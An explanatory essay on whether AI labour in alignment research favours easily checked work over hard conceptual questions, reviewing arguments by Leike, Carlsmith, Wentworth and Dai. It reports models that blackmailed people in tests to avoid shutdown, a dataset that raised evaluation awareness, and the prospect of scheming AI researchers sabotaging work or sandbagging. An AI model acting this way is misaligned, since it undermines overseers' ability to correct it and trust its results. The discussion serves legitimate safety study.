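# The streetlight risk in AI-assisted alignment research

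## The streetlight effect and AI labour in alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they grow more capable. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. They do best where someone can check a result quickly, with a test score, an experiment or a proof checker. The streetlight risk is that people, money and computing power shift towards questions whose answers are quick to check, and that the field seems to advance fast while the hardest questions about advanced AI are neglected.

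The streetlight effect is named after an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a street lamp and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them here. The drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. Islamic folklore has a version about the wise fool Nasreddin, who loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

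The American philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to research in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences. Kaplan complained that the "drunkard's search" spoils a good deal of scientific work because investigators look where looking is easy. But Kaplan also allowed that people who laugh at the drunkard may be wrong, since it can be sensible to try an unlikely place first just because the light is better there.

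Some made-up numbers show when that holds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where a minute's search would find them nine times in ten, and a 90% chance that they are in the park, where a minute's search would find them one time in fifty. The first minute has a 9% chance of success under the lamp and a 1.8% chance in the park, so the drunk should start under the lamp. If he finds nothing in that minute, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls to about 1%. Another minute would then have about a 1% chance of success under the lamp and a 2% chance in the park, so he should move to the park.

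The streetlight effect is searching where results are easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be. Unlike the drunk, who knows he lost his keys in the park, researchers seldom know where the answer lies, and much of the dispute over alignment research is about this.

### Work that is easy to check and work that is not

A deception benchmark measures how often a model misleads someone across a set of test situations. Researchers can check whether they have lowered a model's score by changing the training data and running the test again. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In tests, many models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike's colleagues wrote some example data and some training prompts to counter this sort of behaviour, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero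 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

No benchmark settles what would count as evidence that a superhuman system is safe. A low deception score, for example, is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. People have to argue about whether it would, and they often disagree. Leike says that once people can no longer follow what a model is doing, alignment work would feel like improving a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

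Leike calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. In a post on X, Leike wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste, meaning a practised sense of which questions and results are worthwhile. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on the dangers of handing alignment research to AI agents, defines fuzzy tasks more narrowly, as those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. The extra condition matters because more judges and more time should help when criteria are merely missing, but when people tend to err in the same direction, a larger panel will mostly agree on the same mistake.

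Leike counts automated alignment research as a whole among the hard fuzzy tasks, and reports that Anthropic's team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. The remedy he proposes is to make parts of the work measurable. One case is the study of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Its measure is the "performance gap recovered":

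(trained model's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − supervisor's score)

If a weak supervisor scores 60 and the strong model could score 90 with perfect training, the gap is 30 points. If the strong model scores 84 when trained by the weak supervisor, it has recovered 24 of those points, or 0.8 of the gap. An AI agent can raise this fraction without relying on anyone's taste, but someone still has to judge how closely the set-up resembles the real problem.

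A single task can also be partly crisp and partly fuzzy, with many fuzzy decisions leading to a crisp final score. A reader commenting on Leike's essay points out that a model writing research code makes dozens of small judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether a quantitative metric improved. In "normal science", such as physics, biology and neuroscience, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, or whether the mathematics is correct. (The historian Thomas Kuhn used the phrase more narrowly, for puzzle-solving within an accepted theory.) In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can't rely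 mainly on experiment or proof, so evaluation comes down to "just thinking about it". Humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these fields than in normal science.

In Carlsmith's view, much alignment research is empirical and looks like normal science, so he is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it, though less easily than "number-go-up" research, which is judged by a rising score. Work on the deception benchmark is number-go-up research, while a study that tests a hypothesis about why a model deceives is normal science. What would count as evidence of safety in a superhuman system is mostly a conceptual question. Checkable work includes all number-go-up research and any normal science that a cheap experiment or a proof checker can confirm, while most hard-to-check work is conceptual.

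### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of the property they care about, such as a deception score in place of honesty. Proxies are unavoidable and many are good, but problems start when people optimise for them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In alignment, training that lowers a deception score may make a model more honest, or it may make the model better at recognising the test, and the score falls either way. Leike reports that Anthropic found one training dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, and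 Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the measured improvement. That is somewhat reassuring, but reaching that estimate required a second kind of measurement, one that looked inside the model.

### How much of the research AI already does

Even forecasts of when AI will automate AI research rely on proxies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has complained that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as computing power and data, when they want to know how close AI is to doing the research itself. Anthropic tried to measure this more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In it, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

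The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the AI's part in it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work was rated "collaboration" or higher, but none was rated fully autonomous. Two limitations are that Claude did the rating and that the index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, of which alignment research is only a part.

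Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude wrote almost all of his alignment team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year before. Claude also did most of the transcript reading and ran standard jobs, such as evaluations and fine-tuning, largely by itself. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Taken literally, that implies the tools raise output per person by roughly 11 to 33%, which is useful but far from transforming the field. The poll predates the jump from 1% to 26%.

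It is harder to say how much all this speeds up research, and the answer depends heavily on the measure. Lines of code are also a proxy, and evidently a loose one for research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Yet in August the company did not believe that AI had made its research even twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

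In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had invited METR to look at internal data and interview staff. According to a summary by the science-communication group Globaia, METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or of 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. Outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is also about "well specified tasks", which are crisp, so it doesn't show whether work on fuzzy tasks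 has sped up.

Google DeepMind's account was more modest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, reported no significant acceleration of the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies also measure different things, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's index records who leads a task, and an AI can lead a quarter of a laboratory's tasks without much changing its overall pace if the slow steps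 are among the other three quarters.

### The risk as a chain of four claims

None of these figures shows that alignment research is looking in the wrong place. To get from "AI does much of the work" to "the hardest questions go unworked" takes four claims:

1. AI speeds up checkable alignment work more than hard-to-check alignment work.
2. Effort follows the speed-up, so that people, money and computing power move towards the work that AI has made fast.
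3. The questions that lose out matter to whether advanced AI turns out safe.
4. Progress on the checkable questions does not answer the neglected ones, even indirectly.

The full worry depends on all four claims, and any of them could be false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

Each of these might fail. AI may help with arguments nearly as much as with experiments. Even if it helps much more with experiments, researchers may not shift towards them, because a sensible research manager might move people to whatever AI cannot do once experiments take almost no effort. The neglected questions might also matter less than their reputation suggests. Some are hard to check because they are confused, and Carlsmith mentions, without counting on it, the possibility that alignment is easy enough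 to solve with a small amount of human work.

The claim that checkable progress leaves the neglected questions unanswered is probably the most contested. Carlsmith expects empirical work to help a great deal with those questions, because AI researchers can test and improve the methods people use to evaluate arguments and supervise other AIs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons for pessimism that apply even if AI agents don't sabotage anything. The agents' research could contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Even correct results could be combined wrongly into an overconfident safety assessment, which could convince a company to release a system it doesn't realize is misaligned.

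People who accept that AI speeds up checkable work take three main positions on what comes next. Alignment researcher John Wentworth, who opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) by retelling the joke about the drunk, argues that most of the field already works on what is easy instead of on what might decide humanity's survival. Cheap AI labour could reinforce that pattern. Carlsmith would use AI for the checkable work first, then use the results to make the conceptual work safer to automate. Others expect human judgement to become more valuable as AI makes execution easier, so that people spend more of their time choosing questions and weighing answers.

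## The case that measurable work crowds out the hard questions

Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared problems and methods, and that progress would then speed up. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says he gave up that hope because he thinks the research programmes that attracted followers were the ones with easy problems. He expects this to continue.

In the essay, Wentworth gives an account of how the field came to be streetlighting. He takes as given that it is, links to other posts for the arguments, and accepts that most people in the field probably have some reason why the charge doesn't apply to their own work.

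### How easy problems win

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even where its supervisors can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If Alice had persisted, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results.

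Funders can't easily measure how much a researcher's work improves humanity's chances of survival, but they can see that the researcher is making progress on something, so they reward that. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems, and that each year 90% of those on easy problems stay, compared with 50% of those on hard ones. After three years, about 36 people remain on the easy problems and 6 on the hard ones, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

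Wentworth points out that a field would fill with people doing easy work even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so their presence isn't by itself evidence that the field is working on the wrong problems. Showing that it is requires a separate argument that Bob's results don't help, which the essay only asserts here. One commenter objected that the known theoretical objections to debate don't rule out a version that combines several imperfect methods.

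Wentworth argues that AI companies also favor theories of safety that suit them. In his example, a hypothetical chief executive, "Sam", wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers, "Eliezer" and "Paul". Eliezer believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, read loosely, might sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. (The names refer to OpenAI's Sam Altman and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.) Sam may be sincerely worried about safety and just bad at noticing when a conclusion suits him.

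Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because newcomers also drift towards easy problems on their own. His example is Carol, who also takes up eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that if something tampers with the sensors people rely on, problems can become undetectable, so nobody can find them by trial and error or train them away. She wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to an easier problem. Wentworth calls this flinching away, and thinks Carol justifies it afterwards. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem, say that solving an easier version is still useful, or hope that near-term AIs will solve the hard version. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider whether the switch is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

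This is hard to test from outside. As another commenter pointed out, adding an assumption and solving an easier version first are standard ways to attack a hard problem, so researchers who are avoiding the problem and researchers who plan to return to it would describe their work in much the same way. We might be able to distinguish them by their later work, since those who simplified as a first step should eventually try to remove the simplification.

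The same commenter thought Wentworth had overlooked the opposite error, "perseveration", or sticking with an approach that isn't working. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Christiano once published a list of 27 points on which he differs from Yudkowsky. A researcher who sets out to attack "the core problem" may therefore spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter guessed that around 2018 decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, and thought in hindsight that this was far too much. He also suspected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had favoured decision theory partly because it was the problem it could best hire for, which would be a streetlight effect among theorists.

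I think hard-to-check work does lead researchers to persist with failing approaches, which weakens any advice to simply work on the hard problems. But this doesn't cancel the selection effect, because a dead end that produces a steady supply of papers can last much longer than one that produces nothing, which funders eventually notice.

### Where AI labour comes in

One of Carol's justifications, that near-term AIs will solve the hard version, is now close to being a plan. A commenter on Wentworth's essay warned early on that automated alignment research could suffer from the same streetlight effect, because both the models and the people directing them lean towards easier problems. The commenter thought that models would, by default, probably be much better at "prosaic" safety work, which deals with AI systems of roughly the present kind, than at the core problems, and hoped to build software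 that would steer AI labour towards the core problems.

A recent experiment shows how the bias can start with a sensible choice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen, Kirchner and their co-workers set AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures. They chose failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, such as deception and sycophancy, so that they could tell whether the agents had succeeded. They warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

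The worry is that a feedback loop follows. Agents produce results quickly on measurable failures, and people turn the results into papers. Funders see the output and pay for more. The papers and the records of the agents' work become training data, so the next models are even better at the same kind of research. In the invented field above, 36 people worked on easy problems and 6 on hard ones. If AI multiplies the output of the 36 by five and does nothing for the 6, the ratio of easy to hard work goes from six to one in people to thirty to one in papers. A newcomer, human or AI, who reads the literature would find little about the hard problems.

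This loop is a conjecture, though each step is plausible. Funders and research managers could break it by deliberately funding neglected work, but they would need to know that research effort was poorly balanced. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* classifies dividing resources among research directions as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, and no benchmark shows whether too many people are working on, for example, lowering deception scores.

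Some researchers want more of the field's work to be measured numerically. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that without a measure of progress, a field struggles to recruit people and its researchers can't tell which approaches are working. He proposes a measure for alignment auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model. Researchers would build test models with planted flaws and count an auditing tool as progress if it helped an AI agent find more of them.

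The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they mislead people. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, which they won't do by optimising a proxy someone else designed. Ngo also argued that the bigger a scientific advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but asked for objections to his particular metric. He added that solving a problem nobody else can is one good way to show that an insight is real.

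The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether the planted flaws are enough like the dangerous ones. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher in the discussion, feared that they wouldn't be. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that an early one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

Marks's proposal also shows that AI labour can create new measures as well as speed up work on old ones. Human auditors who know what the planted flaw is can't usefully look for it again, but a researcher can run a fresh copy of an AI auditor as often as necessary. Only these repeated runs make the success rate a number that people can track over a project. AI has made part of a hard problem checkable if the test models are realistic, which is Greenblatt's question. Otherwise, it has given researchers another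 easy problem to work on.

The strongest pull may be away from alignment research altogether and towards capabilities research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed that people can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on their own fallible judgement for alignment. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not get a second try at aligning it. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

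### Legible and illegible problems

Wentworth is concerned with what researchers choose to work on, while Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, is concerned with what company leaders and governments do once the researchers succeed. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in alignment, so he was puzzled that he felt bad when Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic to work on it. He explains why in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025).

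Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, until someone solves it. His examples include models that help with terrorism on demand or say they want humanity to go extinct. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy the system with the problem unsolved.

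Suppose a company will have a very powerful system ready in year 4, and researchers will solve an illegible problem by year 8 and a legible one by year 10. If leaders wait for a solution to the legible problem, they deploy in year 10, when both problems are solved. Now suppose AI agents speed up work on the legible problem, so that researchers solve it by year 6. Leaders then deploy two years before the illegible problem is solved, so the faster progress has made things worse. This is why Dai thinks work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He compares it to work on AI capabilities, which also brings deployment forward.

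If someone explains the illegible problem well enough for leaders to recognise it, the leaders will wait until year 8 and deploy with both problems solved. Dai therefore says that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks this above working on an illegible problem directly, because even a correct solution may never reach a deployed system if the people in charge don't see what it is for. He adds that researchers who succeed in making their problem legible should consider moving on, because more work on it brings deployment forward while other problems are still illegible.

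A problem can be legible to leaders even when work on it is hard to check. For example, a leader can recognise that nobody knows how to oversee a superhuman system, although no easy test would confirm a solution. But test results are one of the main ways leaders learn that a problem exists or has gone away, so AI that speeds up checkable work will probably solve legible problems faster than illegible ones.

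Dai was at first reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because he thought most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists several. Power that people gain through AI could corrupt their values. Human morality may owe much to status games, in which case an AI that faithfully carried it out could produce frightening results. AI systems may also be bad at philosophy, which would matter if people came to rely on their advice about such questions. One commenter asked why these questions couldn't wait until people have built an AI that accepts correction, but acknowledged that this leaves open who would correct it.

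Dai doubts that anyone can make all these problems legible to everyone who matters. He suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that deciding based only on the visible ones is therefore very risky.

### Whether leaders wait for the problems they can see

If leaders in the example would deploy in year 4 whatever happens, faster work on the legible problem only helps, because the problem stays open for two years after deployment instead of six. If they would wait until that problem is solved, faster work adds two years of running the system with the illegible problem open. Assuming a year with either problem open is equally dangerous, the speed-up does net harm only if the chance of their waiting is above two-thirds. If the illegible problem is four times as dangerous per year, the threshold falls to one-third. Dai's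 conclusion therefore depends on how likely leaders are to wait and how much more dangerous the illegible problems are.

A commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders wait at all. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

Anthropic is a better test because it once put something like Dai's assumption in writing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues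 that if one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Leaders can evidently see that a problem is unsolved and still decide to go ahead if they expect their rivals to.

Competition was only part of the reason. Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic sought more evidence, including from a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company says this uncertainty weakened the case for action across the industry. This supports Dai's argument, since a clearer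 problem might have prompted other companies and governments to act too.

Visible problems do sometimes delay development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks over safety concerns and was letting other paused work resume as it met stricter standards. Dai's argument predicts roughly this pattern, in which work restarts as people fix the visible problems. But two weeks is little time to solve a problem that nobody in charge has recognised. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

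Dai answered such doubts by narrowing the claim from "legible" problems to problems that are likely to hold up deployment. The logic then holds, but the argument covers much less of alignment research. One commenter used Carlsmith's new job as an example, arguing that Anthropic is very unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave is mediocre. If Carlsmith didn't work on that document, the commenter argued, it would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

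Legibility also comes in degrees and depends on the audience. Executives may not recognise a problem that every alignment researcher knows about. Work on a half-recognised problem can make it easier to see, and experiments are good at this. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the point of its blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This checkable work made a problem more legible, which is what Dai asks for. Anthropic's training has since brought the measured blackmail rate down to about zero. On Dai's argument, this calls for caution, because policymakers who learned about misalignment from the blackmail result may conclude from its disappearance that the larger problem has gone too.

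Another commenter argued that problems usually become easier to work on as they become more visible, because researchers can then reproduce them in test models. Dai's comparison assumes that visible and less visible problems are equally tractable. If visible problems are more tractable, a researcher may get so much more done on one that it is the better choice even if the work leads to somewhat earlier deployment.

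Dai also applies the distinction between legible and illegible problems to AI systems that do alignment research. People can notice when an AI isn't really trying, even in fairly easy tasks, and have a good chance of correcting it. Honest mistakes on the hardest problems are less legible, so Dai thinks a lack of ability could be a more serious danger.

Wentworth replied that Dai's argument was close to his own thinking, but he disagreed about the mechanism. He thinks that progress on legible problems often itself makes the illegible ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The ratings reward whatever looks good to the raters, so the training can remove the obvious faults and leave the ones that raters miss. If he is right, the harm can occur even if leaders wait. He isn't very worried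 that the progress will give people false confidence, and he distrusts arguments that something shouldn't be improved because others will respond badly.

Christiano, who helped develop this kind of training, has defended work on it. As Dai restates the defence, an obscure problem, such as how to align systems much more capable than people, may first require work on a visible one, such as how to align current models. Researchers who skipped the visible problem would then lack the knowledge and skills they need for the obscure one. Dai accepts that this could be true in some cases, but he questions how far the dependency goes and asks whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

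## The case for doing the checkable work first

Carlsmith makes a fuller version of Christiano's argument, in which AI does most of the work. In the streetlight joke, his plan to start with the checkable work would have the drunk use the light to build a torch for searching the park. Carlsmith wrote the essay while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, months before he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was moving to Anthropic, which has an interest in the argument.

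### The alignment MVP

The plan is to build what Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product good enough to use. Leike applied the term to alignment in 2022.

An aligned superintelligence could do the research expected of an alignment MVP, so building the MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build the MVP too, and it could help them with the rest. But they might manage to align a researcher of roughly their own ability and still fail with a superintelligence, which Carlsmith thinks would be more likely to scheme, better at corrupting the evidence from tests and harder to supervise.

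Building a helper before doing a job isn't always efficient. Carlsmith gives the example of folding your own laundry. Building one first makes sense when the job is hard, the helper would make a big difference, and building the helper is much easier than doing the job. He thinks alignment probably meets these conditions. He also worries that if AI greatly accelerates capabilities research while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

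An alignment MVP could work under supervision, with people reviewing its research as it appears and stepping in only when they see a problem. One commenter on the essay worried that this allowed a "shell game" over which alignment work has to happen before the MVP exists and which can wait. Carlsmith replied that the analysis wouldn't change much if readers assumed the more demanding version, an AI that can make long-term plans and is ready to take over the research. That assumption makes the target clearer, but it also means that people must trust a more capable system before they get most of its help.

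### From empirical to conceptual work

The first step is to automate empirical alignment research. Carlsmith thinks its experiments are in some ways easier than those of other sciences. Researchers can read and alter a model's internals, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain, and they can run tests at computer speed. The second step is to use this automated labour to work on methods for evaluating conceptual research.

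Carlsmith argues that people could automate conceptual research without first doing a lot of it, just as they could build an AI physicist without making much progress in physics themselves. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an alignment MVP needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. But he accepts that deciding whether the MVP is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence will require a lot more conceptual work, so his disagreement with Wentworth is largely about what to do first. He doesn't argue for any particular split of effort in the meantime.

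The essay suggests several experiments for the second step. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the AI's help. The physicists can't judge string theory well themselves, but the researchers know the answers and can see which methods of supervision work. Researchers could test methods for judging forecasts similarly, with an AI trained only on data from before a certain date. For philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a forceful objection, even though they rarely settle the big questions.

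### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation of research, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

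Suppose an AI agent writes an argument that a model with a low deception score will stay honest once it is more capable than its testers. Reviewers could check the output by breaking the argument into steps or by judging a debate about it between two AIs. To learn how much these methods help, researchers could first try them on arguments with planted mistakes. For example, reviewers might catch 30% of those mistakes alone and 80% with AI help.

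Researchers could evaluate the process by training the agent on easy questions and testing it on harder ones they can still check. If the quality of its work doesn't drop, they have some reason to expect good work on questions they can't check. They could also study the agent's internals for signs that it is trying to please its reviewers. Suppose the combined evidence suggests that 20% of its arguments on questions they can't check contain a serious mistake.

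If the reviewers then find nothing wrong, the chance of a serious mistake falls from 20% to about 15% if they worked alone, or to about 5% if they had AI help. This assumes they never object to a sound argument. If half the agent's arguments were flawed, the chance of a serious mistake would still be about 17% after reviewers with AI help found nothing wrong.

These invented figures show how the two kinds of evidence combine, but both kinds would come from stand-ins for the real task. Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones. A commenter also pointed out that an AI trained on easy questions may learn to give either right answers or answers that look right to people, which are usually the same on easy questions. On hard questions the two differ and nobody can mark the work, so the 20% could be badly wrong without any warning. The string theory experiment partly addresses this,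 because the researchers know the right answer even if a wrong one fools the physicists. It can't show that the method works on questions no human can answer.

Carlsmith acknowledges that each method may have limits. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however well the task was divided, and experts facing superhuman research might be in the same position. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* casts doubt on both methods because nobody can directly measure how agents perform on the hardest fuzzy tasks, and existing oversight techniques handle correlated evidence badly.

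A scheming AI, one that deliberately hides its aims to gain power, could behave well in tests and then sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Evidence about the process behind the research would then mislead people, so they would have to rely on checking the output. Carlsmith thinks people can check experiments much better than conceptual arguments, which is another reason to begin with experiments.

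### The plan inside AI companies

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In episode 24 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), Leike discussed the team's aim of building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike now leads alignment work at Anthropic.

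In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes much the same goal. He argues that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they could follow what such a model was doing because alignment research is their own field. But as Carlsmith points out, experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so whether a model matches them depends on which experts one asks.

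Leike expects much of the fuzzy work to be measurable. Anthropic's researchers already use AI agents to audit models for bad behaviour and to attack the safeguards meant to contain them. Where no metric exists, he suggests that people write a marking scheme, let AI optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. If the models have poor research taste, they could compensate by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones.

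He adds that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's time. That is only partly reassuring, because an afternoon spent choosing a question can determine what months of experiments are about. His best guess is that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks because the ones with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, which left the team's techniques little to improve. If so, the failure reflects the tasks available for testing more than the techniques, though researchers would still need better tasks.

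Another objection, from a reader of Leike's essay, is that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same ones. Leike agreed that this was a concern, but he expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, so they could notice shared errors and prompt the models to avoid them. He also argued that most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much. His reply works for errors that people can recognise, which excludes the systematic mistakes that human reviewers share.

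In April 2026, Leike explained on X why Anthropic had set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that they can't fully judge alone. He wrote that progress there would let the agents take on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly. This closely fits the two-step plan, since the agents' crisp task was meant to lead to fuzzy ones. In a later X post, *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade*, Leike recalled a time when about 12 people worked on alignment and described current research as increasingly automated.

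Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a similar reason for starting with measurable problems. It argues that safety research must be automated to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Anthropic finds it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded, but all ten failures its agents worked on had benchmarks. For privacy violations, for instance, Claude had three public benchmarks to improve on. Anthropic next wants Claude to get better at measuring subtle failures, which would move the work towards fuzzier problems. It acknowledges that its automated audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it hasn't tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

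### Objections from readers of Carlsmith's essay

One commenter thought Carlsmith underrated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. When the commenter looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter thought the shorter figure measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells, and that most of it drifts away without being reabsorbed. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers, so finding the mistake requires asking what the experiment measures. The commenter suspected that some alignment experiments contain similar mistakes.

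Carlsmith agrees that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If somebody suggests that the shorter figure measures the wrong thing, other scientists can probably test that. He treats Einstein's relativity the same way, as a huge conceptual breakthrough that people could check with mathematics and observation.

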